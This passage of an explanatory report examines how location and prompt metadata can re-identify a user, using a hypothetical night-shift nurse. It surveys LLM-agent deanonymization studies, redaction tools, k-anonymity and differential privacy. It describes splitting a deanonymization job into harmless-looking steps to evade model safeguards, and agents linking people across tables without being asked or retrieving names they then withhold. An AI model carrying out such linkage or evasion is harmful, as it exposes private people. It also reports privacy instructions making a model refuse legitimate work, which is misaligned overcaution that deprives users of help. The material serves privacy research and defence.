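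Inferences like these can go well beyond what a person chose to make public. From one of the two Netflix records, Narayanan and Shmatikov worked out the man's political orientation and made what they called strong guesses about his religion, neither of which his public IMDb ratings had disclosed. They also wondered whether his dislike of *Super Size Me*, a documentary about fast food, implied something about his size. That guess is much weaker, but somebody could still store it with the others.

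### How often are the guesses right?

According to Thees and colleagues, Staab and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models could infer attributes such as location, income and sex from short pieces of public text. The models' first guess was right up to 85% of the time, and they worked at about a hundredth of the cost of human investigators and 240 times their speed.

A correct guess means more when it is hard to be right by chance. A random guess at someone's sex would be right about half the time, while a random guess at their city would almost always be wrong. The models in that study read people's own words, which often hint at where they live or what they earn. The digest has no such sentences, so 85% is not an estimate of how well a model would do with places and hours.

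A model with good overall accuracy can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose 5% of the app's users have a sleep disorder, and a model flags 80% of those who have one and 10% of those who don't. Among 1,000 users, it would flag 40 of the 50 who have a disorder and 95 of the 950 who don't, so about 70% of the people it flagged would not have one. The model would classify 895 users correctly, fewer than the 950 it would get right by flagging nobody.

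The nurse could easily be one of the 95, because she sleeps for five hours in the middle of the day after a night shift. If an insurer or employer acted on the flag, the mistake could harm her as much as a correct inference would. She would also find it hard to correct, since she may not know that anyone has made the inference.

### If nobody ever learns her name

Even if nobody links the digest to the nurse, the provider would still have a record of a person who works nights, sleeps about five hours after a shift, goes to a gym, a clinic and a place of worship, and wants to know why she is tired. Her question and the clinic visit together are stronger evidence of a health problem than either would be alone.

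If ten digests were linked by the user number, the provider could see the clinic visits become weekly and the gym visits stop, which might suggest an illness or a pregnancy. Someone could use this information to show the user adverts for sleeping pills. The model could also reply as if she were ill when she is only short of sleep.

How much these details matter depends on who has them and what they use them for. Ganesh and colleagues criticise tools that remove fixed categories of words from prompts, because a detail that is sensitive in one setting may go unnoticed in another. An hour at the gym is an ordinary detail to a fitness coach, but it might lead an insurer that is paying the same user for a back injury to question the claim.

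## How does a trace become a name, and what have language-model agents changed?

An insurer can use a gym visit against the nurse only if it knows the digest is hers. The hospital's payroll office could work that out from its own files. Most others would have to link the places to a name using auxiliary data, which is outside information they match against the trace, such as a telephone directory, a population register or a social media profile.

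The attempts that researchers have published on location data follow much the same four steps:

1. Find the anchor places from the hours the phone spends at each spot.
2. Turn the coordinates of those places into addresses.
3. List the people who might live or work there, using public records.
4. Look for further evidence that fits one of these candidates and not the others.

A failure at any step can end the attempt or produce the wrong name. If each step independently worked 70% of the time, a four-step chain would work about a quarter of the time.

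### Krumm's drivers

Krumm (2007), in *Inference Attacks on Location Tracks*, tried this on 172 drivers whose names and home addresses he already knew. They were Microsoft staff and their relatives, and each had kept a GPS receiver in the car for at least two weeks. Krumm compared four ways of finding a driver's home. The most accurate took the median location of the car's last stop before 3 a.m. each night. At least half of its guesses were within about 61 metres of the right house.

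He then looked up the nearest name in a free online telephone directory. With the best methods, he named 9 of the 172 drivers, or about 5%.

Krumm found roughly where most of the drivers lived but could not name them. The map service that turned coordinates into addresses was poor. It matched only 1.2% of the recorded points to the drivers' own homes, though people surely spend more of their time at home than that. The directory listed only 33% of the drivers under their own address. Of the other addresses, most were missing from it, some were listed under a different name, and some were in buildings with several homes. Even a perfect attack could have named only about 57 people with this directory, and the nine Krumm named are 16% of those. He expected both the maps and the directories to improve, because they had plenty of harmless uses.

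### Giving the chain to an agent

A language-model agent is a model that can use tools, such as web search, and choose its next action based on what it finds. Thees and colleagues built a system of such agents to get from a location trace to a person's name without human help. They recruited 43 people in Switzerland who agreed to let the researchers try to identify them from their home and work addresses. For each participant, they simulated three weeks of GPS readings around the real home and, if there was one, the real workplace. They added invented leisure stops to make the home and workplace harder to find.

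The system works in seven stages. The first two check the data and find the anchors. The next two turn the anchors into addresses, list possible employers near the workplace, and look up the home in the Swiss federal register of buildings. The last three rank candidates from public directories, look for independent confirmation of the best one, and give a verdict. Later stages can add detail to an address but can't change it, so the system can't adjust the home to fit a name it has already found. Checks between the stages stop the run if the evidence is too weak.

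How precisely a run can identify someone depends largely on the type of building. If the home is a single-family house, the system can name one person. In a small building with several homes, it can normally identify only the household, and a large apartment block may end the run. This matters for the results because 22 of the 43 participants lived in buildings with more than one household.

Thees and colleagues also searched the web themselves to judge which participants anyone could have named. The table compares their judgement with the system's answers.

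| What the researchers judged possible | System named one person | System found a household | System gave no name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming one person (25 participants) | 18 | 2 | 5 |
| Finding the household only (2) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Neither (16) | 1 | 1 | 14 |

The system returned 19 names, and 18 were correct. It therefore identified 42% of the 43 participants, or 72% of the 25 it could have named. An attacker would care most about the share of returned names that were correct, because a real attacker has no list of answers to check them against. With only 19 names, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to 99%. The one wrong name linked a trace to someone who could suffer for another person's movements.

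In two of the seven misses, the system found the right household and therefore the participant's surname. In another two, it found the right name but rejected it because it couldn't verify the workplace or because the home appeared to be in a building with several households. A less cautious attacker would have named more people, probably with more mistakes.

Each attempt cost $2.24 on average and took 17 minutes of computing without human supervision. All 43 finished within a day and cost about $96 in total.

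Thees and colleagues compare their 72% with Krumm's 5%, but the two figures have different denominators. Among all participants, the rates are 42% for Thees and colleagues and 5% for Krumm. Among those whom the available records could have named, they are 72% and about 16%. The improvement is large either way, but it isn't clear how much of it is due to the agents. Krumm used real recordings from cars, which people sometimes park far from their homes, while Thees and colleagues generated their readings around the right address. Maps and online records have also improved since 2007. Testing a conventional program with the same sources would have helped to separate these causes, but Thees and colleagues didn't do this.

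The paper lists other limits. The researchers ran the system once per person, so they don't know how often it would give the same answer twice. All the participants were in one country, and the check on buildings relied on that country's register, though many other countries have something similar. Websites that block automated visitors might hinder a much larger attack. Real traces could be harder to identify, because GPS readings are often noisier than the simulated ones, or easier, because they include real leisure places that an attacker could compare with membership lists or event listings.

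Thees and colleagues also did not measure how well a human investigator would do. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with professional investigators on a related task, answering intrusive questions about the family, relationships and location of consenting volunteers. The agents did as well as the professionals at an eighteenth of the cost. A Chinese news report, 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), puts the amounts at $16 for the agents and nearly $300 for the professionals. These investigations began with a known person, so they are relevant to the searching in the last two steps but not to finding a home in a trace.

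### Matching records without a formula

Agents can also link activity records that contain no coordinates. The original Netflix attack used a scoring formula designed for film ratings. Ko and colleagues instead gave agents a plain description of the task and the records of 1,000 subscribers. For each target, the agent received a few ratings, with some scores off by one star and dates off by up to three weeks.

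With only two known ratings, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 found the right record 79.2% of the time, against 56.0% for the older formula. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 managed 53.3%, and its results varied widely between samples. The 56.0% slightly understates the older formula, because that version tolerated date errors of only two weeks, and a version that allowed three weeks reached 60.2%. With four ratings both agents did somewhat better than the formula, and with eight there was almost no difference. The agents' advantage was therefore greatest when evidence was scarce, though only GPT-5 had it there. The bigger change may be that the agents could match records without anyone having to write a formula.

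Ko and colleagues then tried a task with no fixed list of candidates. They drew on the search histories of about 650,000 users, which the internet company AOL had published under code numbers in 2006. After removing histories in which people had plainly identified themselves, they chose 40 that kept returning to the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests. An agent with web search proposed names, and the researchers could corroborate 10 of them by hand from public evidence. In one case, searches about a specialised profession, local institutions and particular venues together fitted a single person.

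Ten out of 40 is a poor estimate of the rate for AOL's users in general, because the researchers picked histories that looked promising. d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset*, using Google searches that had gone through anonymisation measures set by the European Commission. They compiled public profiles of 98,501 people who had taken part in conferences, sports events and similar activities, then looked for those people's searches in the data. Google staff checked the suspected matches, and the confirmed rate was 0.094%, or fewer than one in a thousand.

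d'Entremont and colleagues consider that risk insignificant, as their threshold was 0.47%. But each confirmed match took about three hours of work, worth €105, and they say that a cost this low wouldn't deter an attacker. The two results are compatible. A few people can be easy to name even when an attack on everybody nearly always fails, and the Google data had also undergone much more treatment than the deletion of names.

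### Linking people by accident

In those tests, somebody asked the agent to make a match. Ko and colleagues also tested whether agents would identify people without being asked. Their benchmark, InferLink, gives an agent two invented tables of ten records each, one anonymised and the other from a second source. Exactly one person appears in both. In the harmless version of the task, the user might ask whether customers who write more reviews also spend more.

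Claude 4.5 identified the person in both tables in 77% of these harmless tasks, and GPT-5 in 13%. When the shared details were mainly places and times, such as the start of the working day and entries to a restricted area, the rates were 70% and 25%. When the user asked for anyone who appeared in both tables, the rates across all types of detail rose to 92% and 85%.

Suppose the nurse's hospital gave an agent its rota and a file of digests from a staff wellness scheme, and asked whether night work harms sleep. The agent might match the digests to names on the rota simply because that was a convenient way to answer. A hospital has far more than ten employees, so the match would be harder than in InferLink, but the manager who asked could learn whose sleep was worst without trying to.

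An instruction to protect privacy cut Claude 4.5's rate in the harmless tasks from 77% to 7%, while the share of the work the model completed fell only from 97% to 92%. When the user had named a target, however, the same instruction reduced the completion rate from 99% to 45%, because the model also refused legitimate parts of the job.

A model may find a name without stating it, which a developer who checks only the final answers would miss. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested agents on invented interviews based on real people. In 37% of the answers that withheld the name after a privacy instruction, the agent had retrieved it during its search.

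### Anonymous accounts and interviews

Agents can also identify people from what those people write, which often mentions a job, a city or a past employer. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) selected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then asked an agent with web access to identify each user. It correctly named 226 of them (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

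Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these users were easier to identify than most pseudonymous users, since someone who links to a LinkedIn profile isn't trying to hide their identity. They argue that this bias inflates the share of people an attacker can name more than it affects the share of guesses that are wrong.

They also built a search that starts from a LinkedIn profile and looks for the same person's forum account. With 90% of its matches correct, it found 68% of the accounts among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. An adaptation of the Netflix method found 0.1%. The older method needs both sources to have the same kinds of facts arranged in columns, while a language model can recognise that a comment about a former job fits a line in a CV.

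*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) describes an attack on interviews that Anthropic had published, with some details redacted, about how people use AI at work. Li took the 125 interviews with scientists, selected 24 that mentioned published work, and linked six to particular publications. Some were theses, which have only one author and so identified the interviewee. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. Lermen and colleagues later tried to identify 33 of the scientists and believe they named nine correctly and two wrongly.

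Li reported the problem to Anthropic the day after the release. The company replied that participants had agreed to publication of their transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

When Wen and Li extended the search to all 1,250 interviews, they verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. Most participants hadn't described anything as distinctive as a published research project. The nurse's digest contains nothing that distinctive either, but her question could. If she wrote that she had been tired since moving to a new stroke unit in March, a local news story about the unit's opening could identify her ward.

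Providers could try to make their models refuse such searches, but Lermen and colleagues doubt this would work, because an attacker can split the job into summarising a profile, searching, and ranking the results, each of which looks harmless. Li got past safeguards in a similar way. An attacker could also do part of the work with a model on their own computer, where no provider would see it.

The biggest change is the cost. Lermen and colleagues point out that a skilled investigator would recognise the same clues as their agents, but few people would pay an investigator to identify an unknown nurse from a sleep app. If 20,000 people in her city used the app and an attacker had precise traces for all of them, one attempt to identify each person would cost about $45,000 in total at the Swiss study's average price.

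### Which steps does the digest's rounding obstruct?

The app rounds each place to 0.01 degree, so the digest doesn't contain precise traces. The rounding doesn't obstruct the first step, because the app has already labelled the nurse's home and workplace and an attacker doesn't have to work them out from her hours.

The second step is much harder. Thees and colleagues' system places a home in a patch of roughly 11 by 8 metres, and the nurse's square has 10,000 times that area. If the square has 3,000 residents, as in the earlier example, it contains far too many addresses for the system to choose one, and the system's checks would probably end the run at this step.

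Krumm tested rounding by moving the location points onto coarser and coarser grids. Without rounding, his best method found the correct home address of 22 drivers. The number fell as the grid got coarser, and reached zero for all four methods at 5 km. But his program took only one address for each point, so on a coarse grid it could succeed only if the driver happened to live beside a grid point. An attacker could instead keep every address in the square and use other facts to narrow them down. The test therefore doesn't establish that a square has to be 5 km wide to be safe, or that 5 km is wide enough.

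The nurse's workplace is one of those facts, and rounding hides it less well than it hides her home. If her work square has only one hospital, someone who works in that square from 20:00 to 08:00 very likely works at the hospital. Golle and Partridge warned, in a passage that The Register (2009) quoted, that blurring that protects people when an attacker knows only their approximate home may fail once the attacker also knows their approximate workplace.

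For the third step, an attacker could therefore start with the hospital's staff instead of the residents of the home square. Public sources might not be enough for this. Of the 43 Swiss participants, 33 appeared by name on a company website, but a hospital may not list its ward nurses, and few public pages give anyone's shifts. Rounding therefore gives an outsider a longer list of people to check, but it doesn't make the search impossible.

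Rounding offers less protection in the fourth step. Once an attacker has a few candidates, the gym, the place of worship and the nights worked can help to choose between them. A post about a Tuesday night shift or a photograph at the gym would match the digest even though its squares are a kilometre wide. If the attacker settled on the nurse, her name and employer could lead to much more information about her. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used details like these to build profiles from public sources. Each profile took ten minutes and cost less than $3, and more than 90% of the facts were accurate.

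Someone who starts with names can skip the difficult second step. The payroll office can round every nurse's address to 0.01 degree, find those in the digest's home square, and check them against the rota. A colleague who knows roughly where the nurse lives and which gym she uses could make the same comparison from memory.

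## What does removing personal identifiers achieve, and where does it stop?

The payroll office and the colleague can both match the digest to the nurse even though her app has stripped identifiers from it. When a record has fixed fields, a developer can leave some of them out. The nurse's question is harder to clean because she types it herself and might mention anyone or anything. A developer may therefore run the whole prompt through a stripping tool, which has to find the identifiers before it can remove them.

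### How the tools work

The simplest tools use pattern rules. A rule can find an email address by its @ sign and domain without interpreting the surrounding sentence, but names have no fixed pattern. In *LLM-Redactor*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) found that rules alone caught every email address and IP address in their test prompts but missed every person's name. A developer who knows a format can add a rule for it. Adding a rule for codes beginning with "EMP" cut the share of employee numbers that the study's fuller tool missed from about 80% to zero.

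To find names and places, tools add a recogniser, a model trained on text with such items already marked. Microsoft's free tool Presidio combines a recogniser with rules. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a newer recogniser, is small enough to run on a laptop (OpenAI, 2026). For each token (a word or piece of a word), it estimates the likelihood of each of eight kinds of private information, including names, addresses, dates and passwords. It then picks the most plausible sequence of labels for the whole text, so that a street address is labelled as one item instead of several fragments.

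A language model can also do the redacting. In *Guarding Your Conversations*, Uzor, Al-Qudah and colleagues (2025) ran a small model on a desktop computer and told it to remove personal information from each question while keeping the meaning. They sent only the rewritten question to ChatGPT. In early trials, the small models added details that weren't in the original questions, so the researchers added an instruction to be brief.

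Some replies need to include the real details. If the nurse asks for a letter to her manager, the tool can send "PERSON 1" in place of the manager's name and keep a table on her phone that links the two. The phone then puts the name into the reply. *Veil-Then-Reveal* (Elmahallawy, Shaaban and Carroll, 2026) uses realistic substitutes instead, so the model receives an ordinary sentence about somebody else. The method erases the table of substitutes when the session ends. Its guarantee covers only the details that it detects.

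### Running the digest through one

Suppose the developer passes the nurse's question and digest through a tool of this kind.

| Part of the request | What the tool would probably do |
|---|---|
| Her typed question | Remove a name or phone number, but leave "my new stroke unit" |
| Coordinates of the five squares | Leave them, unless it has a label for locations |
| Place categories, such as clinic | Leave them |
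| Times at each place and times asleep | Leave them, unless it treats them as identifying dates |
| Hours in each category of app | Leave them |
| User number | Miss it in a separate field; perhaps mask it as an account number in the text |

Almost everything in the digest passes through Privacy Filter unmasked, because the user number is the only direct identifier. The filter might mask some of the coordinates or times, since its address label covers specific locations associated with a private person and its date label covers any date or time that identifies one, but it is unlikely to do so consistently. In OpenAI's tests on simple English sentences, it found only 21% of addresses and 22% of dates when no nearby words indicated what they were.

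A developer could set a tool to mask every place and time, but the model can't explain why the nurse is tired without the times she works and sleeps. Replacing only the places with placeholders would leave her routine visible. Tools usually give a repeated value the same placeholder to keep the text coherent, so she would still spend her working nights at "PLACE 1".

Elmahallawy and colleagues offer two ways to disguise dates. One scrambles each date separately, which would destroy the order of the nurse's week. The other shifts all the dates in a document by the same hidden number of days, which normally preserves the gaps between them. The payroll office could then compare her pattern of night shifts with the rota at different starting dates until it matched someone. Ten linked weeks would match far fewer nurses than a single week, which might match many.

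### What a detection score counts

OpenAI reports that Privacy Filter scored 97.4% on a public benchmark after corrections to the benchmark's labels. This is an F1 score, which combines recall, the share of the private text that the tool found (98.1%), with precision, the share of the text it marked that really was private (96.8%):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

These rates are measured per token, so they don't show how many prompts end up with no identifiers. If a tool caught 98% of identifiers, each independently of the others, about 18% of prompts with ten identifiers would still contain at least one (1 − 0.98^10).

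A filter's score also depends on the text it is tested on. Privacy Filter scored 54.5% on a set of invented legal and medical questions, partly because that set counts only details about the person asking. Training on a tenth of the set's training data raised the score to 96.2%. *CyberCane* (2026), a study of phishing detection, notes that identifiers researchers plant in templates are easier to find than those people write naturally. When a person checked 28 emails that the study's tool had cleaned, 8 of the 25 personal identifiers were still there. With so few examples, the true share missed could be from about 13% to 56%.

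Tools also delete text they should keep. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) reports that Presidio missed 159 names in tutoring transcripts and, in 65% of the messages it redacted, removed something that was not personal information. Nearly everything it labelled a driving licence number was something else. A tool could easily make the same mistake with the digest, which consists largely of numbers.

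All these scores measure success against a list of items labelled as private. An hour at the gym is not on the list, so leaving it in does not lower a tool's score. *BodhiPromptShield* (Ma, Wu and Yan, 2026) defines the exposure of a prompt with no labelled items as zero and leaves such prompts out of its averages. If the labels covered only direct identifiers, the digest without its user number would have zero exposure, even though the payroll office could still identify the nurse.

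### When the circumstances identify someone

Agyemang and colleagues tested text with and without explicit identifiers. They wrote 1,300 prompts from templates and labelled 4,014 sensitive spans of text. The prompts include 500 pieces of prose full of names and contact details, 300 configuration files and similar texts containing passwords and keys, 300 samples of company code, and 200 passages that identify someone only through circumstances, such as a finance chief whose wife works for a competitor.

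The researchers compared eight techniques. Three are practical for most developers: answering a prompt on the user's own computer when a small model can manage it, replacing identifiers with placeholders, and having a local model rephrase the text. A fourth adds noise by swapping random words. The other four rely on special hardware, cryptography or splitting the model between machines, and they mostly tested simplified stand-ins for these.

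The table gives the share of labelled spans that leaked. A span counts as leaked if the text sent to the provider contained the whole span or at least four consecutive characters of it.

| Technique | Explicit identifiers | Identifying circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | 81.2% | 100% |
| Rules and a recogniser | 15.3% | 95.0% |
| Rules, a recogniser and rephrasing | 13.9% | 94.1% |
| Local answers where possible, no stripping | 6.3% | 46.8% |
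| Local answers, then stripping and rephrasing | 0.6% | 43.6% |

The 0.6% is low in large part because many prompts never left the computer. The local model kept 94% of the prompts with explicit identifiers there, but only 54% of those with identifying circumstances. In the prompts that did leave, about 10% of the explicit identifier spans leaked, compared with 93% of the spans describing identifying circumstances.

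Matching four characters is a crude way to measure whether text identifies someone through its meaning. The researchers therefore used a small language model to check whether 20 of the passages still identified the same person or organisation. The result was yes for 95% of the originals, 95% after redaction and 100% after rephrasing, so neither technique made a measurable improvement.

That result is weak evidence because a model may be a poor judge of what a person could infer. Ma and colleagues compared a larger model's judgements with those of a human reader on 102 items and found agreement barely better than chance. The reader could learn the sensitive fact from every unprotected text, but from only 24% to 53% of the protected ones, depending on the tool. Stripping can therefore hide more than names when it removes enough of a passage. It would do little to protect the digest, because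 a tool would remove hardly any of the text.

### Copies in memory, searches and tools

An agent can spread a request across several systems. If the nurse's app used one, the agent might search a library of sleep advice, save a note to its memory for next week, and call a tool to book an appointment. Ma and colleagues measured how many of the labelled identifiers reached each of these stages in a simple agent with no protection. The search query contained 49% of them, the memory 100% and the tool call 75%. Memory held the most because it stored nearly the full text, while a search query is a shortened version.

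Removing identifiers from the prompt before the agent copies it reduces all three figures. The best detector cut the share reaching memory to 3.4%, but Presidio cut it only to 60%. On a second dataset, where most identifiers were ordinary names and email addresses, Presidio cut it to 8.9%, so developers can't assume a tool will perform the same on another kind of text.

Exposure also depends on when the system restores the real values. A booking tool may need the nurse's name, but the model that plans the booking doesn't. When the system restored the values during planning, 51% of them were readable in the text released to the agent, compared with 1.6% when it waited until the authorised tool call.

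The digest contains little that such a system would hold back. The system could store the places and hours in memory, and next week's request might include them again. The provider would then have two weeks of the nurse's movements in one prompt, even without a user number to connect them.

### The attacker the tests leave out

Words left in a text can reveal the ones a tool removed. When Ma and colleagues gave an attacker four candidates for each hidden value, the attacker chose correctly 64% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

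Gu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *PromptGraph*, built a tool that hides some of these clues too. It gives each phrase a privacy score, based on whether the phrase looks like an identifier and how much hiding it weakens a local model's guesses about the person. It also estimates how much pairs of phrases depend on each other. It then looks for the set of phrases that gives the highest value of

total privacy score of the hidden phrases − λ × total strength of the links broken

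A larger λ keeps more of the text intact. In tests with Llama 3.1, an attacker inferred a sensitive attribute 35% of the time, compared with 70% when pattern rules masked the text. Ignoring the links cut the attacker's success to 24%, but accuracy on medical questions fell from 25% to 12%. The same conflict between privacy and accuracy would arise with the digest, because the nurse's shifts help explain her sleep.

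The attacker in this study sees the cleaned prompt, the model's reply and a public description of the method. Gu and colleagues exclude "attacks using records specific to the user". That limit is workable for studying what text reveals by itself, but it leaves out the most serious threat to a trace, since the hospital's rota, the gym's entry log and a colleague's knowledge of the nurse's habits are all records specific to her. Elmahallawy and colleagues do assume that a provider may have outside information, but they give no guarantee about what it could infer from the details their tool leaves in place.

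### A user number that never changes

The random user number already lets the provider link the nurse's digests to each other, and a hashed email address would do the same because it never changes either.

To prepare data for *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) had to identify which conversations in WildChat, a public collection, came from the same person. They combined a hashed IP address with two details that browsers send, the preferred language and the software in use. This let them sort 172,509 conversations into 25,357 users without reversing any hashes.

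Anyone with a list of email addresses can also find the address behind a plain hash by hashing each one and looking for a match. Mixing a secret key into the hash prevents this, but if the key never changes, the provider can still link requests that carry the same hashed address.

Joining the weekly digests matters because each added week rules out more people. Suppose the nurse has 40 colleagues on her ward, and each has a 50% chance of working the same nights as she does in any week. About 20 of them would fit one digest. If the weeks were independent, each colleague would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of fitting ten in a row, and there would be a 96% chance that none of them did. A repeating rota would leave more candidates. But once someone had named her from any one week, they could use the number to link her name to all the others.

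The developer could change the number every week, or with every request. This would have several costs:

- The provider could no longer store her history under one number. The app would have to keep past weeks itself, and sending them again would undo the change.
- A user whom the provider had blocked could return with a new number. The provider might then have to act against the whole app.
- To investigate a complaint or delete her data on request, the developer would need a list of all her past numbers, which would itself be sensitive.

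A new number may not protect the nurse if the rest of her request identifies her, as Creţu and colleagues' results on call records suggested. Pham and colleagues modelled users who switch from named accounts to a relay service that hides who they are, and matched each anonymous conversation to the most similar earlier one. With a threshold that wrongly accepted no more than 10% of strangers, they linked at least one conversation to the right person for 50% to 75% of about 30 programmers, and for up to 10% of the 500 to 1,500 WildChat users in each test. Replacing identifiers or rewriting the text made a negligible difference. Programmers are probably easier to recognise because they often return to the same project, and the nurse may be easier to recognise because she returns to the same five places.

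Search records can also be joined without user codes. Sánchez, Manzanares-Salor and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *Anonymous in Name Only*, examined Google searches after Google had removed user identifiers and exact times, run detectors for 42 types of sensitive item, and filtered out rare terms. In six months of Irish data, 44% of records were still unique. The researchers named several people by joining searches for directions that started from the same Irish postcode, which identifies a single property. They looked for revealing patterns, so these cases don't show how many users are at risk. In a much larger test on data treated under the same rules, d'Entremont and colleagues confirmed very few matches.

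### Is stripping still worth doing?

Ganesh and colleagues argue that these tools create a false sense of safety. They reviewed 31 research papers on protecting prompts and found that more than three quarters proposed a method meant for every use of a language model, while more than half did not discuss its limits. All 11 public tools they examined were for general chatbot use. They also criticise tools that let people trade privacy for usefulness on a sliding scale, because the risk depends on the situation and people interpret the scale differently.

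They consider stripping personal identifiers suitable for someone who wants help with casual emails, but not for an employee handling confidential documents or a runner who fears that a leaked training plan will lead to targeted adverts. The nurse's case is closest to the runner's, since her digest also describes her health and routine.

Ganesh and colleagues argue that imperfect protection may not be better than none, because people who feel protected may share more than they otherwise would. This is plausible, though they don't measure it. If the app told the nurse that it removed all personal information, she might feel free to mention the stroke unit.

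Removing identifiers reduces some common risks. A stranger who obtained a leaked log couldn't search it for the nurse's name or ring her number, and an employee who opened a few prompts to fix a fault wouldn't learn who she was. An attacker would have to identify people one at a time, though Lermen and colleagues showed that AI agents can do this cheaply.

The case for removal is strongest for credentials. A password or an API key can do harm once somebody reads it, even if the reader doesn't know whose it is, and the surrounding text rarely contains enough to reconstruct it. Agyemang and colleagues' rules caught every Amazon access key but missed ordinary passwords. Privacy Filter found 96.5% of the credential text in a collection of code, but a quarter of what it marked was not a credential.

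The tools also add little delay. In Agyemang and colleagues' tests, detection and replacement took less than 50 milliseconds per prompt, while rephrasing took about two seconds. The answers lost some quality, since a model used as a judge rated the answer to the original prompt higher in 75% to 80% of comparisons.

OpenAI states that Privacy Filter is "not an anonymization tool". The nurse's app could tell her just as clearly that it removes her name and contact details but still sends data on her whereabouts, working hours and sleep times.

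## Can coarsening, noise or summarising make the metadata safe?

Stripping identifiers leaves the places and hours in the digest unchanged. The developer could also make these less precise, add random errors to them, or replace them with a summary. Some of these methods limit what anyone can learn from the record, whatever else that person knows, but others protect the nurse only as long as an attacker lacks some piece of outside information, and the developer can't check whether the attacker has it.

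### Rounding and k-anonymity

The app already rounds each place to 0.01 degree, so the coordinates reveal only which square the nurse lives in. Rounding doesn't guarantee that anyone else lives in the same square. Hers may have 3,000 residents, but one in the countryside could contain a single farmhouse.

k-anonymity sets a minimum size for the crowd. A dataset is k-anonymous if every record has the same quasi-identifiers as at least k − 1 others. To make the digests 20-anonymous, the developer would enlarge the squares and widen the time bands until each digest matched at least 19 more. The phone can't do this alone because it doesn't know what other people's digests contain, so the developer's server would have to collect them all first.

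Even then, grouping doesn't hide a fact that is true of everyone in the group. If all 20 people in the nurse's group went to the same clinic, anyone who knew she was in the group would learn that she went there.

The guarantee also covers only one release at a time. Suppose the app has 20,000 users, and every week the developer puts the nurse in a new group of 20. An employer who could list the members of her groups from two different weeks would know that her user number belongs to somebody on both lists. If the developer formed the groups at random, there would be a 98% chance that only the nurse was on both. Real groups would overlap more, since people with similar routines would tend to be grouped together again, but each new week could still remove a few candidates.

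Two releases from different companies can have the same effect. Suppose a fitness app also rounds the nurse's home to a square of this size, but its grid is half a square north and half a square east of the first. Someone with both records knows that she lives where the two squares overlap. The overlap is a quarter of the original area, with perhaps 750 residents instead of 3,000.

Some location services hide a user's real location by sending it along with k − 1 decoys. *Geo-Indistinguishability* (Andrés, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) points out that this works only if the attacker finds every decoy as plausible as the real location. An attacker can discard a decoy in the middle of a river, for example. If the nurse's phone chose new decoys every week, her home would be the only place that kept appearing. The paper concludes that nobody can prove a system is k-anonymous without assuming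 something about what the attacker already knows.

### How researchers found a hidden city

A developer might instead try to hide users' real locations by shifting everyone's coordinates by the same secret distance. The publishers of YJMob100K, a public dataset of the movements of 100,000 people in Japan over 75 days, did something similar. They replaced the coordinates with positions on a grid whose location they didn't disclose, and the dates with day numbers. Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi recovered the real coordinates and dates in *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2026).

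The researchers looked for the city by comparing where people in the dataset gathered with public population maps of Japan's ten largest cities. They tried eight orientations of the grid, because the publishers might have flipped or turned it, and grouped its 40,000 cells into 25 blocks to reduce the effect of odd values in single cells. After a flip and a quarter turn, the grid matched Nagoya almost perfectly. An earlier study had already pointed to Nagoya. The researchers then shifted the grid across the map in small steps, keeping each shift that improved the match. They describe the result as accurate to the metre, but they report a step of 0.01 degree, or about a kilometre, so the real precision may be lower.

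Recovering the dates took less work. Activity in the busiest residential cells revealed which days were working days, and the pattern of weekends showed that day 0 was a Sunday. Five days off fell outside weekends, one of them on a Tuesday. Between 2015 and 2024, only one 75-day period had Japanese public holidays on exactly those days. It began on 15 September 2019, and the Tuesday was the holiday for the emperor's enthronement. On this calendar, an unusually quiet Saturday was the day Typhoon Hagibis reached Japan.

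Mishra and colleagues measured how many users could be singled out, but chose not to name anyone. Two random points, each a cell and a time, were enough to single out about 97% of users. Home and work cells alone singled out 68%, and adding one more regular place raised this to 91%. The dataset covers only a sample of the region's population, so some of these users probably match someone outside the sample.

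This attack depends on the combined pattern of many people, so a single digest would not be enough. But a provider that received thousands of digests from one city, all shifted by the same distance, could try it.

### Noise with a mathematical limit

Differential privacy takes a different approach. It limits how much one person's data can change what an observer sees. Let M be a calculation that includes some random noise, and let D and D′ be two databases that differ only in one person's data. M is ε-differentially private (ε is the Greek letter epsilon) if, for every such pair and every set of results S,

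Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]

A smaller ε gives more privacy. If ε is ln 4, or about 1.39, no result is more than four times as likely with one version of the person's data as with another. This limit holds whatever the attacker already knows, which is its main advantage over k-anonymity.

It is too strict for someone who wants to use a map. If a phone reports only its own location, the rule requires every possible location to produce nearly the same reports, and the service could not tell a user in Paris from one in London. Andrés and colleagues therefore let the limit depend on distance. They call their version geo-indistinguishability. A method K, which takes a true place and reports a random one, satisfies it if, for any two places x and x′ and any set of reported places Z,

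Pr[K(x) is in Z] ≤ e^(ε × d(x, x′)) × Pr[K(x′) is in Z]

Here d(x, x′) is the distance between the two places, so ε is now measured per metre. In the paper's main example, ε is ln 4 / 200 m, which means that if two homes are 200 metres apart, no report is more than four times as likely from one as from the other. This limit is two for homes 100 metres apart and 1,024 for homes a kilometre apart. The method can therefore hide which street someone lives on, but it does little to hide the district.

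To produce such a report, the phone moves the true location in a random direction by a random distance. The chance of landing near a given point falls exponentially with its distance from the true location:

density at z = (ε² / 2π) × e^(−ε × d(x, z))

The average displacement is 2/ε, or 289 metres in this example. The reported point is within 690 metres of the true one 95% of the time, and within a kilometre 99.2% of the time.

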